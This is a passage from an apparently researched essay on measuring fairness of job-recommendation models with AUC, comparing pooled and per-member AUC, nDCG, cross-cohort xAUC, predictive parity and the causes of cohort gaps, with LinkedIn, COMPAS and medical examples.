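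Averaging AUC across the users in a cohort requires a choice of weights. *Decoupled Multimodal Fusion for User Interest Modeling in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2025) weights each user by the number of items shown to them, while *SAILRec* counts every user equally. For example, a cohort might have one member who saw 300 jobs and has an AUC of 0.90, and three who saw 20 jobs each and have an AUC of 0.60. Weighting by jobs seen gives an average of 0.85, and weighting members equally gives 0.675. Equal weights seem right for a fairness check, which is about how the platform serves people. If users are weighted by jobs seen, high AUCs for a few heavy users could hide poor service to everyone else.

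Per-member AUC can't be computed for a member who applied for nothing, because there are no positive examples, so both *SAILRec* and the Taobao engineers leave such cases out. On a job site this could remove a large part of a cohort. If every member saw 17 jobs and had a 1 in 17 chance of applying for each, about 36% would apply for none. Real applications cluster among active seekers, so the true share would probably be higher. A check of service quality ought to include members who saw nothing worth applying for. Pooled AUC includes the jobs they skipped, but only compares them with other people's applications. A platform could at least report the share of each cohort that has no per-member AUC.

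Liu and colleagues do not state which kind of AUC they used for STAR. It was probably pooled AUC, because the graph network is trained on separate member-job pairs and standard software computes pooled AUC from a column of labels and a column of scores. If so, the similar AUCs for urgent women and urgent men may largely reflect how well the model separates frequent applicants from infrequent ones within each group. The jobs on women's individual lists could still be ordered less accurately than those on men's.

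### What a ranking measure leaves out

If we halve every score in the first example, the applied jobs have scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the skipped jobs have 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The same 10 pairs are still in order, so the AUC is still 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a pApply of 0.4 means a 40% chance of an application.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is harmless as long as the platform uses them only to sort one member's jobs. But LinkedIn also blends in promoted jobs. If the blending model weighs pApply against an employer's bid, halving all women's scores would move promoted jobs higher on their pages without changing the AUC for women.

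AUC also does not depend on how often members apply. If each skipped job in the example is replaced with ten identical copies, 100 of 120 pairs are in order, and AUC is still 0.83. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, note this property in studying scores for decisions such as bail and lending. The property is useful for comparing cohorts because urgent job seekers apply far more often than casual ones, and a measure that rose with the application rate would favour them automatically.

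The same property limits what AUC can show about how well the model serves each cohort. One cohort might see 20 suitable jobs in every 100, and another only one. If the model ranks suitable jobs above unsuitable ones equally often in both cohorts, their AUCs are the same, although the second cohort has far fewer suitable jobs to choose from.

### The top of the list

AUC gives a ranking mistake the same weight wherever it occurs in the list. Moving an applied job up past one skipped job adds the same amount to the AUC at position 2 as at position 200. But most people don't read to the end of a long list, so a mistake near the top affects them more than one near the bottom.

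Two common alternatives to AUC give more weight to the top of the list. Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* jobs that the member applied for. nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each job the member applied for a credit of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position in the list. The credit is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. nDCG is the total credit divided by the total for the best possible order. In the seven-job example, the member applied for the jobs at positions 1, 3 and 4, and their credits total 1.93. The total for the best order is 2.13, so the nDCG is 0.91. Precision at 3 is 2/3.

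The table compares two invented lists of 20 jobs. The member applied for two jobs in each list.

| | Positions of applied jobs | AUC | nDCG | Precision at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 1 and 12 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| List B | 6 and 7 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0 |

In each list, a skipped job outranks an applied job in 10 of the 36 pairs, so the AUCs are equal. But a member who reads only the first five jobs finds one to apply for in list A and none in list B. If the model tended to produce lists like A for men and lists like B for women, comparing the AUCs of the two groups would show no gap.

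Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, prefers measures that focus on the top of the list when users are likely to examine only the highest-ranked items. AUC can also be adapted to do this. *Attention Weighted Mixture of Experts with Contrastive Learning for Personalized Ranking* (2023), on shopping searches, reports AUC for the first ten results as well as for the whole list. *Lower-Left Partial AUC* (2024) discusses a version that compares positive examples only with the highest-scoring negative ones. In the seven-job example, keeping only the top quarter of the skipped jobs leaves just the one that scored 0.8. Only one of the three applied jobs outscores it, so the figure drops from 0.83 to 0.33.

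However, top-of-list measures work badly when successes are scarce. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested four small language models as job recommenders, each with two kinds of prompt. They divided 523 job seekers into 36 groups by degree, experience and field of study. The average nDCG over the first ten recommendations was between 0.012 and 0.050, and the worst quarter of groups averaged 0.000 in all eight tests, so these scores can't show which recommender treats the worst-served groups best. Half the groups had seven members or fewer, so LinkedIn's main cohorts would not have this problem, though small crossed cohorts might. AUC works better with sparse data because it still distinguishes a suitable job at position 15 from one at position 500. It would be sensible to use both kinds of measure and investigate any cohort for which their results conflict.

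### The choice of negative examples

Whether an AUC of 0.85 is good depends on which jobs the positives are compared with. If the seven-job example also included 96 jobs that the platform never displayed, such as nursing posts for an accountant, all with scores below 0.1, there would still be two misordered pairs, but out of 300. The AUC would rise from 0.83 to 0.993 even though the member's page had not changed.

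*Supercharging Recommender Systems using Taxonomies for Learning User Purchase Behavior* (2012) has a more extreme example, from a shopping dataset with over a million products. If the one product a customer bought is 10,000th in the model's list, the AUC is still about 0.99, compared with 0.9999 if it is 100th. AUC therefore barely distinguishes a useless recommendation from a poor one.

STAR's negatives are harder to rank below the positives, because the retrieval stage and an earlier ranking model selected them before the member saw them. They also match the decision a member makes, so they are better for measuring how well the model serves members, even though they leave out any job the retrieval stage missed.

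AUC depends much less on the number of negatives than on their type. Discarding half the skipped jobs at random would leave the expected AUC unchanged, whereas discarding the easy ones would lower it. An AUC is therefore comparable only with others from the same kind of test. The older graph network scored 0.8447 in the main experiments on STAR, but 0.7324 in an appendix where Liu and colleagues used less training data and a smaller validation sample. That drop is unrelated to who the members are, yet it is larger than any cohort gap a platform would be likely to tolerate.

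### Four kinds of gap

An AUC gap is the difference between two AUCs, and a platform can choose the pair in at least four ways. It can subtract the overall AUC from a cohort's AUC, compare two cohorts, such as women and men, or compare the cohorts with the highest and lowest AUCs. It can also subtract the old model's AUC from the new model's AUC for the same cohort.

The next table shows how these can conflict. A platform is choosing between two models, P and Q, to replace its old one. The three seniority cohorts are the same size and each AUC is averaged over members, so the overall AUC is the mean of the three cohort AUCs.

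| | Old model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level AUC | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mid-career AUC | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Senior AUC | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Overall AUC | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Entry-level minus overall | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Entry-level minus mid-career | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Best minus worst | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Entry-level, new minus old | | +0.02 | +0.01 |
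| Senior, new minus old | | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Q is fairer when measured by the gap to the overall figure or the gap between the best and worst cohorts, but P is fairer when measured by the gap between entry-level and mid-career members. P also improves on the old model for every cohort, while Q is worse than the old model for senior members. A platform that rejected any model with a best-to-worst gap above 0.05 would reject P and accept Q, even though Q serves no cohort better than P does.

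That result is hard to defend as fairness to job seekers, at least if showing a job to one person takes nothing from another. Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) warn in *Minimax AUC Fairness* that forcing group differences to be small can reduce overall accuracy. They propose raising the lowest group AUC instead, using comparisons between members of different groups as well as within them. Applying their rule to the within-cohort figures here would mean choosing P, whose worst-served cohort has an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the alternative.

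The overall AUC is an awkward baseline if it is pooled. Kallus and Zhou show that it is a weighted average over every combination of cohorts, including pairs in which the applied job comes from one cohort and the skipped job from another:

overall AUC = sum over all *a* and *b* of *p*ₐ × *q*ᵦ × AUC(*a*, *b*)

Here *p*ₐ is cohort *a*'s share of the applied jobs, *q*ᵦ is cohort *b*'s share of the skipped jobs, and AUC(*a*, *b*) compares the scores of cohort *a*'s applied jobs with those of cohort *b*'s skipped jobs. In the following invented example, urgent members account for 80% of the applied jobs and 30% of the skipped jobs, and the model usually gives urgent members higher scores.

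| Applied job from | Skipped job from | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 24% | 0.75 |
| Urgent | Casual | 56% | 0.90 |
| Casual | Urgent | 6% | 0.53 |
| Casual | Casual | 14% | 0.75 |

The overall AUC is 0.82, yet both cohorts are at 0.75. A check with a tolerance of 0.05 would flag both for trailing the membership as a whole, although they cannot both be served worse than the whole. The overall AUC is higher only because the model can easily rank an urgent member's application above a casual member's skip. Osoba and colleagues' viewer test, which also uses the overall AUC as its baseline, would have the same flaw if its AUCs were pooled. Comparing the cohorts directly, or using per-member averages throughout, avoids this flaw.

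With dozens of cohorts, a platform may want to sum up all the gaps in a single number, but the choice of measure can change which model looks fairest. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, warns that researchers often adopt such measures without studying how they behave. In the job-seeker tests by Rampisela and colleagues, GLM-4-9B was the fairest recommender by range (the best group's nDCG minus the worst group's) when the prompt included the user's traits. Qwen2.5-7B was the fairest by the Gini index, which measures inequality relative to the average, when the prompt left them out. GLM-4-9B's average nDCG was 0.025, half that of Qwen2.5-7B, and such low scores across nearly all users leave little room for a wide range between groups.

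Cohort averages also hide differences among the people in each cohort. On film ratings, Rampisela and colleagues found that the recommender with the smallest differences between groups had a Gini index of 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals, where 0 means perfect equality. A job-matching model could have the same average AUC for women and men even if its rankings were very poor for a third of each group.

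### How far AUC measures quality

Premise 3 is that the AUC of pApply measures quality of service. Whether or not predicting applications is the right aim, this premise holds only if a better AUC goes with a better list.

STAR's gain in AUC came with better results in the live test, which is some evidence that AUC on stored data predicts live performance. But Huzhang, Pang and colleagues (2020) found in *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* that models with good AUC and nDCG on stored data could perform poorly once shoppers used them, and that models with poor scores could perform well.

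They blame this partly on the way items on a page affect one another. A product looks more attractive beside a similar but more expensive one, and a shopper who has just clicked on one item is usually less likely to click on the next. Labels recorded under one order may therefore be wrong under another. A job page probably has the same problem. An accountant who sees two nearly identical vacancies may apply for the first and skip the second. The second then becomes a negative example, though she would have applied for it if it had come first. A new model that reverses the two gets a lower AUC even though its list is just as good. Switching to nDCG would not solve this, because it uses the same labels.

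A fairness check compares two cohorts under one model, so the members' habits and the available jobs can differ between them, whereas a product test holds both constant by comparing two models on the same members. Evidence that AUC tracks improvements to a model is therefore only weak evidence that it ranks cohorts by how well the platform serves them.

Premise 3, which treats AUC as a measure of accuracy, is defensible if AUC is calculated per member on displayed jobs, provided that a top-of-list measure agrees with it and that few members are excluded because they applied to none of those jobs. The premise is much weaker for pooled AUC, which mostly compares jobs shown to different people. Liu and colleagues don't say which version they used, so the similar figures for women and men urgently seeking jobs don't establish that the two groups saw equally well-ordered lists.

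## When members of different cohorts compete for the same opportunity

A jobs page ranks jobs against one another for a single member. Leaving aside promoted jobs, halving the scores of all the jobs on her list would not change their order.

Other products rank people. A recruiter searching for accountants sees members in order of score, so moving one up moves another down. InstaJob, a LinkedIn feature, notifies members about a newly posted job if their score for it exceeds a common cut-off, so that they can be among the first to apply. In either product, a member whose scores were halved would lose opportunities. Premise 1, that recommending jobs does not ration a scarce good, can therefore be true of a model in one product and false of the same model in another, depending on how the platform uses the scores.

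### The advert and the vacancy

Premise 1 is doubtful even on the jobs page, because the vacancies behind the adverts are scarce. For this reason, Nathan, Bied and colleagues call job adverts rival goods in *JoLA*. A recommender that sends most seekers to the same popular postings makes those seekers compete with each other, while other vacancies attract hardly anyone.

Nathan and colleagues measured this on data from the American job site CareerBuilder, with 3,876 job seekers and 4,337 adverts. If each seeker received ten recommendations, an even spread would give every advert about nine. A model trained only to predict applications recommended 35% of the adverts to eight or more seekers. Adding a penalty for neglected adverts raised this to 64%, but the share of seekers whose ten recommendations included a job they had applied for fell from 55% to 49%.

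The second model would score worse on a check based on predicting applications, but it may serve people better, since each applicant would probably face fewer rivals. The study doesn't show whether it does, because it counted recommendations and not hires. Crowding can also differ between cohorts. Suppose the jobs a platform recommends to women attract 200 applicants each and those it recommends to men attract 50. If every applicant for a job has the same chance, a man's application is four times as likely to succeed as a woman's, yet the AUCs for women and men could be identical.

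Job seekers' attention is limited, which is a reason to treat job recommendations as scarce even though they don't stop anyone else from applying. LinkedIn's framework treats places on a recruiter's list of candidates as scarce for the same reason, although the recruiter can scroll further down. The usual objection is that members can find a posting through search or on another site, and that the employer does the real rationing later, when choosing among applicants. This is a fair point, but many job seekers will never search for a job they haven't heard of.

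Premise 1 is therefore a reasonable approximation for ordering one member's jobs, but a poor one for postings with few openings or promoted jobs with small budgets. In those cases, a platform would need to know how much competition there is for the jobs recommended to each cohort, which no version of AUC measures.

### Equal AUCs, unequal notifications

When the platform compares members' scores directly, a model can have similar AUCs within each cohort and still completely exclude one of them. In this invented example, a model scores eight members for one new job, and each woman scores 0.4 less than her male counterpart.

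| | Members who would apply | Members who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Women | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Among the men, the model puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The women's scores are in the same order, so their AUC is also 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.55, the platform notifies all of the men, two of whom won't apply, and none of the women, two of whom would.

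The missing comparisons are those between cohorts. Kallus and Zhou proposed cross-cohort AUC, or xAUC, to measure them:

xAUC(*a*, *b*) = the probability that a positive example from cohort *a* scores higher than a negative example from cohort *b*

Both men who would apply score higher than both women who would not apply, so xAUC(men, women) is 1. Neither woman who would apply scores higher than either man who would not apply, so xAUC(women, men) is 0. The xAUC disparity is the difference between these two values, which here is 1, the largest possible.

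In the weighted average that makes up the overall AUC, each of the four comparisons supplies 4 of the 16 pairs here, so each has a weight of ¼:

overall AUC = (¼ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.75) + (¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0) = 0.625

The first bracket contains the within-cohort part and the second the cross-cohort part. If the model stopped scoring women too low, both cross-cohort figures would become 0.75 and the overall AUC would rise to 0.75, but the two within-cohort AUCs would not change. With the original scores, a check that used the overall AUC as its baseline would pass a model that notifies no women, because both cohorts' AUCs of 0.75 are well above the baseline of 0.625.

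### The COMPAS dispute

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in criminal justice data. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The developer, now called Equivant, replied partly by pointing out that COMPAS had a similar AUC for both groups, which it called accuracy equity.

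Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on 6,167 COMPAS records. They used defendants who did not reoffend within two years as positive examples and those who reoffended violently as negative examples. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Positive examples | Compared with negatives of the same race | Compared with negatives of the other race |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.604 (0.023) |
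| White defendants | 0.701 (0.018) | 0.813 (0.018) |

The model's within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than White defendants who did in only 60% of comparisons, while it ranked White defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black defendants who did in 81%. This gap of 21 percentage points is many times its standard error. A second model, built specifically to rank well, produced almost the same gap.

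Their figures for heart disease are even closer to the invented example. In a model of ten-year risk, the AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. Men who developed the disease scored higher than women who did not in 79.5% of comparisons, while women who developed it scored higher than men who did not in 73.7%. If doctors offered preventive care to the people with the highest scores, women would be at a disadvantage that the identical AUCs do not show.

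However, an xAUC disparity does not prove unfairness, since a disparity between urgent and casual job seekers may only reflect how much more often the urgent ones apply. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when the underlying rates differ, objecting to a disparity means assuming that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of misranking whatever their group. That assumption is plausible for gender in bail decisions but less so for urgency in job notifications, where the model is supposed to respond to the difference.

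### Pairwise measures for ranked lists

Researchers on recommender systems developed much the same idea to test whether a system ranks some groups of items too low. In recruiter search, the items are people. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines pairwise accuracy as the probability that, for the same request, a clicked item ranks above a relevant unclicked item. It splits this measure into intra-group accuracy, where both items belong to the same group, and inter-group accuracy, where they belong to different groups. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) treats equal intra-group accuracy as equivalent to equal AUC across groups.

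The split matters because two searches can have the same overall accuracy but different mistakes. Suppose two searches each return three men and three women. In the first, the recruiter contacts a man ranked fourth, behind two men and a woman. In the second, she contacts a woman ranked fourth, behind all three men. Each chosen candidate outranks two of the other five, so pairwise accuracy is 2/5 in both searches. But the man outranks two of the three women, while the woman outranks none of the men.

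Beutel and colleagues tested a large recommender system in use at Google. On a small share of requests, they picked two relevant items at random, showed them in the second and third positions in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. This avoided relying on clicks influenced by the system's own ranking. They then compared a sensitive group, about 0.2% of all items, with the other items. Each figure is how much higher accuracy was for the other items than for the sensitive group.

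| | Original system | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pairwise accuracy | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Intra-group accuracy | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Inter-group accuracy | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The intra-group gap was largely harmless. Items in the small group resembled one another, so they were hard to rank, and the gap disappeared when the researchers excluded near-identical pairs. A check limited to intra-group accuracy would have led engineers to work on that gap and miss the inter-group gap, which was more than twice as large. Retraining with a penalty for unequal treatment nearly closed the inter-group gap and had no clear effect on users' overall engagement in most live tests.

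Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, warn that comparing AUCs across groups can mislead because it ignores how members of different groups rank against each other. For more than two groups, they compare each group's positive examples with the negative examples of all the other groups combined. This gives one figure per group, which would be convenient for ten regions or five seniority bands.

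*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) explains that it can be impossible to identify the most favoured of several cohorts. Suppose junior members score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, mid-career members 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and senior members 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Juniors outscore mid-career members in five of the nine possible pairs, mid-career members outscore seniors in five of nine, and seniors outscore juniors in five of nine.

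All these measures average over the whole range of scores, but whether a member is notified depends only on which side of the cut-off their score falls. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows that equal AUCs can coexist with large differences between cohorts at the cut-off a platform uses. For example, suppose the members who would not apply score 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in each cohort. The two men who would apply both score 0.7, and the two women who would apply score 0.9 and 0.35. Every within-cohort and cross-cohort AUC is 0.75. Yet at a cut-off of 0.55, both of these men but only one of these women are notified. At a cut-off of 0.85, one of the women and neither of the men is notified.

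By contrast, *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2023) favours AUC-based measures because a model can be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another, and platforms often change their cut-offs. A platform with a fixed cut-off should test fairness there, while one that ranks people in a long list or expects to change its cut-off should test across the range of possible cut-offs.

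### Predictive parity and the outcome test

LinkedIn does not use xAUC as its standard for products that ration opportunities. It uses predictive parity. For an outcome *Y*, such as whether a member applies, and any two cohorts *a* and *b*, this standard requires that:

average *Y* at score *s* in cohort *a* = average *Y* at score *s* in cohort *b*, for every *s*

If women scoring 0.3 apply 40% of the time and men scoring 0.3 apply 30% of the time, the model underrates women at that score. This holds women to a higher standard, because a woman must be more likely to apply than a man to get the same score.

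In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques derive this rule from the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker introduced in 1957 to detect discrimination. An auditor can't see everything an employer knows about applicants, so a difference in hiring rates is weak evidence of discrimination. The test instead uses how people perform once hired, which the auditor can observe. If the weakest women an employer hires outperform the weakest men it hires, the employer has held women to a higher standard.

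The comparison has to be between people who were only just selected. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 0.6 chance of doing the job well. From one group it hires two people at 0.6, one at 0.8 and one at 1, an average of 0.75. From another it hires four at 0.6, five at 0.8 and three at 1, an average of 0.78. The averages differ although the standard is the same. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. A later version of the paper also gives the opposite case, in which a model underrates everyone in one group by 0.2, yet the people selected from each group average 0.9.

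For notifications, the people who only just qualify are those with scores slightly above the cut-off. In a ranked list, any small change in score can change a person's position, so the test compares outcomes at every score.

The outcome test also has limits, because it needs outcomes from both cohorts at similar scores. In the example with eight members, no man and woman have scores in common, and the platform notifies no women, so it has no data on how they would have responded. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If people in some group have rarely used the site, the model may give them scores near zero, and a highly qualified member of that group may never appear in the results. The researchers propose exploration, in which the system would use perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but about whom it has little data, and then learn from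 the responses.

A crude model that gives everyone their group's average score can also pass. Beutel and colleagues use such a model to prove that accurate average predictions for each group do not guarantee a fair ranking. If 20% of men and 10% of women would apply for a job, the model scores every man 0.2 and every woman 0.1. Both scores are correct on average, but notifying everyone who scores above 0.15 would reach all the men and none of the women, however keen an individual woman may be. Comparing within-cohort AUCs would not reveal this, because both are 0.5. An absolute minimum AUC would, which is a good reason to keep one even for products that ration opportunities.

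### What the test found at LinkedIn

Yu and Saint-Jacques tested versions of LinkedIn's InstaJob and People You May Know, which suggests new contacts, for gender bias. LinkedIn had not rolled out these versions widely and later withdrew them, so we can infer little about the site today from the results. They are still a rare example of a platform publishing the size of a bias in one of its own models.

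InstaJob's score reflected both whether a member would apply and whether the application would attract a recruiter's attention. Applications that attracted attention received full credit, and those that did not received partial credit, set by an undisclosed weight between 0 and 1. Among members with similar scores, including those just above the cut-off, men had better outcomes than women, so the model was underrating men relative to women.

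To measure the effect, the researchers corrected the scores for the gender gap and reassigned the same number of notifications for each job to the members with the highest corrected scores. Men would have received 17% more notifications, members of unknown gender 5% more, and women 22% fewer. The total outcome, which counts applications and recruiters' responses, would have changed by less than 1%, because people near the cut-off seldom respond to a notification. A company that tracked only this total would therefore hardly notice the bias.

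The estimate for members below the cut-off is less certain. They received no notification, so the researchers assumed that the gender gap just above the cut-off also applied to them.

People You May Know had the opposite bias. At similar scores, women's suggested connections turned out better than men's, as with People Also Viewed. Correction would have moved women up by an average of 0.43 places and members of unknown gender up by 0.34, and moved men down by 0.37. The later version of the paper omits these numbers and describes women as moving down, which looks like a slip because it still finds that the model underrated them.

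The InstaJob result depends heavily on what counts as a good outcome. Suppose women and men apply for 10% of the jobs they are notified about, but prejudiced recruiters respond to 40% of men's applications and only 20% of women's. If an application without a response counts half as much as one with a response, the average outcome per notification is 0.07 for men and 0.06 for women. A perfectly accurate model would then give women lower scores, send them fewer notifications and still pass the outcome test.

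Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge this limitation. They define algorithmic bias relative to the goal the company gives the model, and leave the fairness of that goal for later work. They think platforms should address recruiters' prejudice through the product, for example by displaying experience more prominently than names and photographs. Handling the model's bias and recruiters' prejudice separately makes it easier to find the cause of a problem, but a woman could still miss a notification because the model correctly predicted that recruiters would ignore her.

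### Why the criteria conflict

When cohorts differ in how often they apply, a platform generally can't satisfy predictive parity, equal error rates and equal selection rates all at once. In the next invented example, a model gives each of 200 members a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are exactly right for both genders. The platform notifies everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
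| Members scoring 0.8 (of whom would apply) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| Members scoring 0.2 (of whom would apply) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Share of all members notified | 50% | 20% |
| Share notified among those who would apply | 80% | 50% |
| Share notified among those who would not | 20% | 6% |
| Within-cohort AUC | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| xAUC, against the other cohort's negatives | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The model satisfies predictive parity but fails every other fairness check. Even the within-cohort AUCs differ by 0.08. Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in the COMPAS data, where their scores were well calibrated for each race despite a large xAUC disparity.

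The reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a cohort that would apply, and let precision be the share of notified members who apply. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share notified among members who would apply, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share notified among those who would not. Then:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [TPR / FPR]

Precision is 0.8 for both cohorts, so the left side is 4. The right side is 1 × 4 for men, whose *p* is 0.5, and about 0.47 × 8.5 for women, whose *p* is 0.32. Two cohorts with different values of *p* can't have the same precision and the same two error rates unless the model never makes one of the two kinds of error. Cui and colleagues cite the general result that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when the share of positives differs between groups.

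Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. The share of a cohort that the platform notifies is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If cohorts have the same TPR and FPR but different values of *p*, their shares differ unless TPR equals FPR, which would make the notifications no better than random.

Enforcing one criterion therefore disturbs another. To notify 35 men and 35 women, the platform would have to pass over 15 men with a score of 0.8 in favour of 15 women with a score of 0.2, which would reduce the expected number of applications from 56 to 47. To reach 80% of the women who would apply, as it does for men, it would have to notify another 48 women with low scores. It would then notify 62% of the women who would not apply, compared with 20% of the men who would not apply.

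### The case for each criterion

Predictive parity suits a company that wants to know whether its model has added bias. Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that a fairness measure should not penalise a model because women and men have different qualifications or preferences, many of which they had before joining the site. Predictive parity also means that a recruiter can interpret a score the same way for any candidate. Its weakness is that it takes the recorded outcomes as given, including any prejudice that shaped them.

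Equal error rates fit the job seeker's point of view better. A woman who would apply for a job has a reasonable complaint if she is less likely to hear about it than a man who would apply, even if fewer women apply in general. This is close to the reasoning behind ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS and behind Beutel and colleagues' pairwise measures. The later version of LinkedIn's paper objects that even perfect estimates of people's qualifications can produce unequal error rates when the groups' qualifications differ. That is true, but the woman is still less likely to hear about the job, even if the model isn't the cause.

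Equal selection rates make most sense when the outcome data are unreliable. If women apply less because the platform has shown them poor matches for years, or because they hold back from jobs that equally qualified men would try for, then predictive parity and equal error rates both rely on biased data. Selection rates avoid this problem because they don't use outcomes, but that also means a platform could meet the standard by notifying the men most interested in a job and a random selection of women. LinkedIn has also worked on reordering recruiters' search results to match the gender mix of the qualified candidates, which is a compromise because it equalises representation only among people who meet the requirements.

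Enforcing these standards reduces some systems' performance more than others'. Google's system lost little engagement when its engineers nearly closed the gap between groups, although the retrained model ranked the small group higher than users' clicks alone would justify. This was an easy case because the affected items were a tiny fraction of the total. Pfohl and colleagues had worse results with medical models. Across 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and patient trait, pushing the groups' score distributions together almost always made predictions worse within groups.

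## Why one cohort's AUC is lower than another's

Suppose a platform finds that its model's AUC is 0.80 for women and 0.84 for men. A gap too large to be sampling error can have several causes, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another. For example, more training data won't help if members' profiles lack the information the model needs. A gap can even appear when the model ranks jobs as well as any model could.

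Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

difference in errors = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. Bias, in this technical sense, is error from using a type of model that is too simple for a group. Variance is error from training on a limited sample. Error rates and squared errors can be split into these three parts. AUC does not split as cleanly, but the same problems can lower a cohort's AUC.

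### Too little training data

A platform that has just opened in Portugal has few Portuguese applications to train its model on, so the model may fit chance patterns in a small sample rather than real preferences. Engineers can test for this by training the model on larger and larger samples and plotting the cohort's results. If the results are still improving at the largest sample, more data should help.

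Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to test how the amount of training data affected a model that predicted who earned over $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Training on 10,000 people instead of 1,000 reduced that gap by 40%. Extrapolating from these results suggested that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, so sample size was only part of the problem.

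The extra data also has to suit the cohort. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added patients from others. Neither the number nor the share of a racial group's patients in the added data reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. In a second dataset, adding more emergency patients to the training data of a model for emergency patients raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 1 point for Black patients. Adding applications from Brazil might therefore improve or worsen the Portuguese platform's model, and the platform would have to test which.

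### Less informative features

A woman returning to work after ten years of caring for children may have a profile that lists one old job. A model trained on a million such profiles could still be unable to predict which jobs suit her now, because the profiles contain too little information. The signs of this problem are a learning curve that has levelled off and an AUC that rises when engineers add a new input, such as her answer to a question about the work she wants.

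Chen and colleagues looked for groups of people for whom better features might improve predictions. Among managers and executives, their income model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the available features may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that finer categories of managerial job could narrow the gap.

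Features that are equally unreliable for everyone can still produce unequal errors across groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data and unbiased outcomes. For example, if profiles give only a rough idea of members' experience, the most accurate model pulls extreme values towards the average, so it tends to underestimate senior members' experience and overestimate junior members' experience. This may matter more when senior and junior members compete for the same opportunity than it does for AUC within a cohort, because lowering all senior members' scores equally would not change the AUC among them.

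### Unreliable labels

In some regions, employers may send applicants to their own websites, where the platform can't see whether they apply. If the platform records these applications as skips, ranking the jobs highly doesn't raise the model's AUC.

Suppose members in such a region apply for two of every 17 jobs they see, and the platform records only one of the two. One in 16 recorded skips is then really an application. If the missing applications are typical of the rest, a pair made up of a recorded and a missing application is a coin toss, so the measured AUC is a weighted average:

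measured AUC = (15/16 × true AUC) + (1/16 × 0.5)

A true AUC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.83. To test whether wrong labels are the cause, the platform could check a sample of skips against employers' records and correct the labels. If the cohort's AUC rises while the model stays the same, wrong labels were lowering the measured AUC. Wrong labels in the training data can also make the model itself worse, and then it needs retraining.

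### Past rankings

If an earlier model showed nurses in one town only hospital jobs, a new model trained on their history can't learn how they would respond to school jobs. An AUC computed from the same history may not reveal this problem, as with jobs that the retrieval stage leaves out.

Doctors' decisions about whom to test create a similar problem in medical data. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) simulated models trained on data that counted untested patients as healthy, then compared the predictions with patients' true conditions. The AUC gap between groups grew with the number of missed cases when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, but stayed at 0.01 or less when they undertested the lower-risk group, because that group had few cases to miss. Undertesting one group created no gap if both groups had the same features and the same risks.

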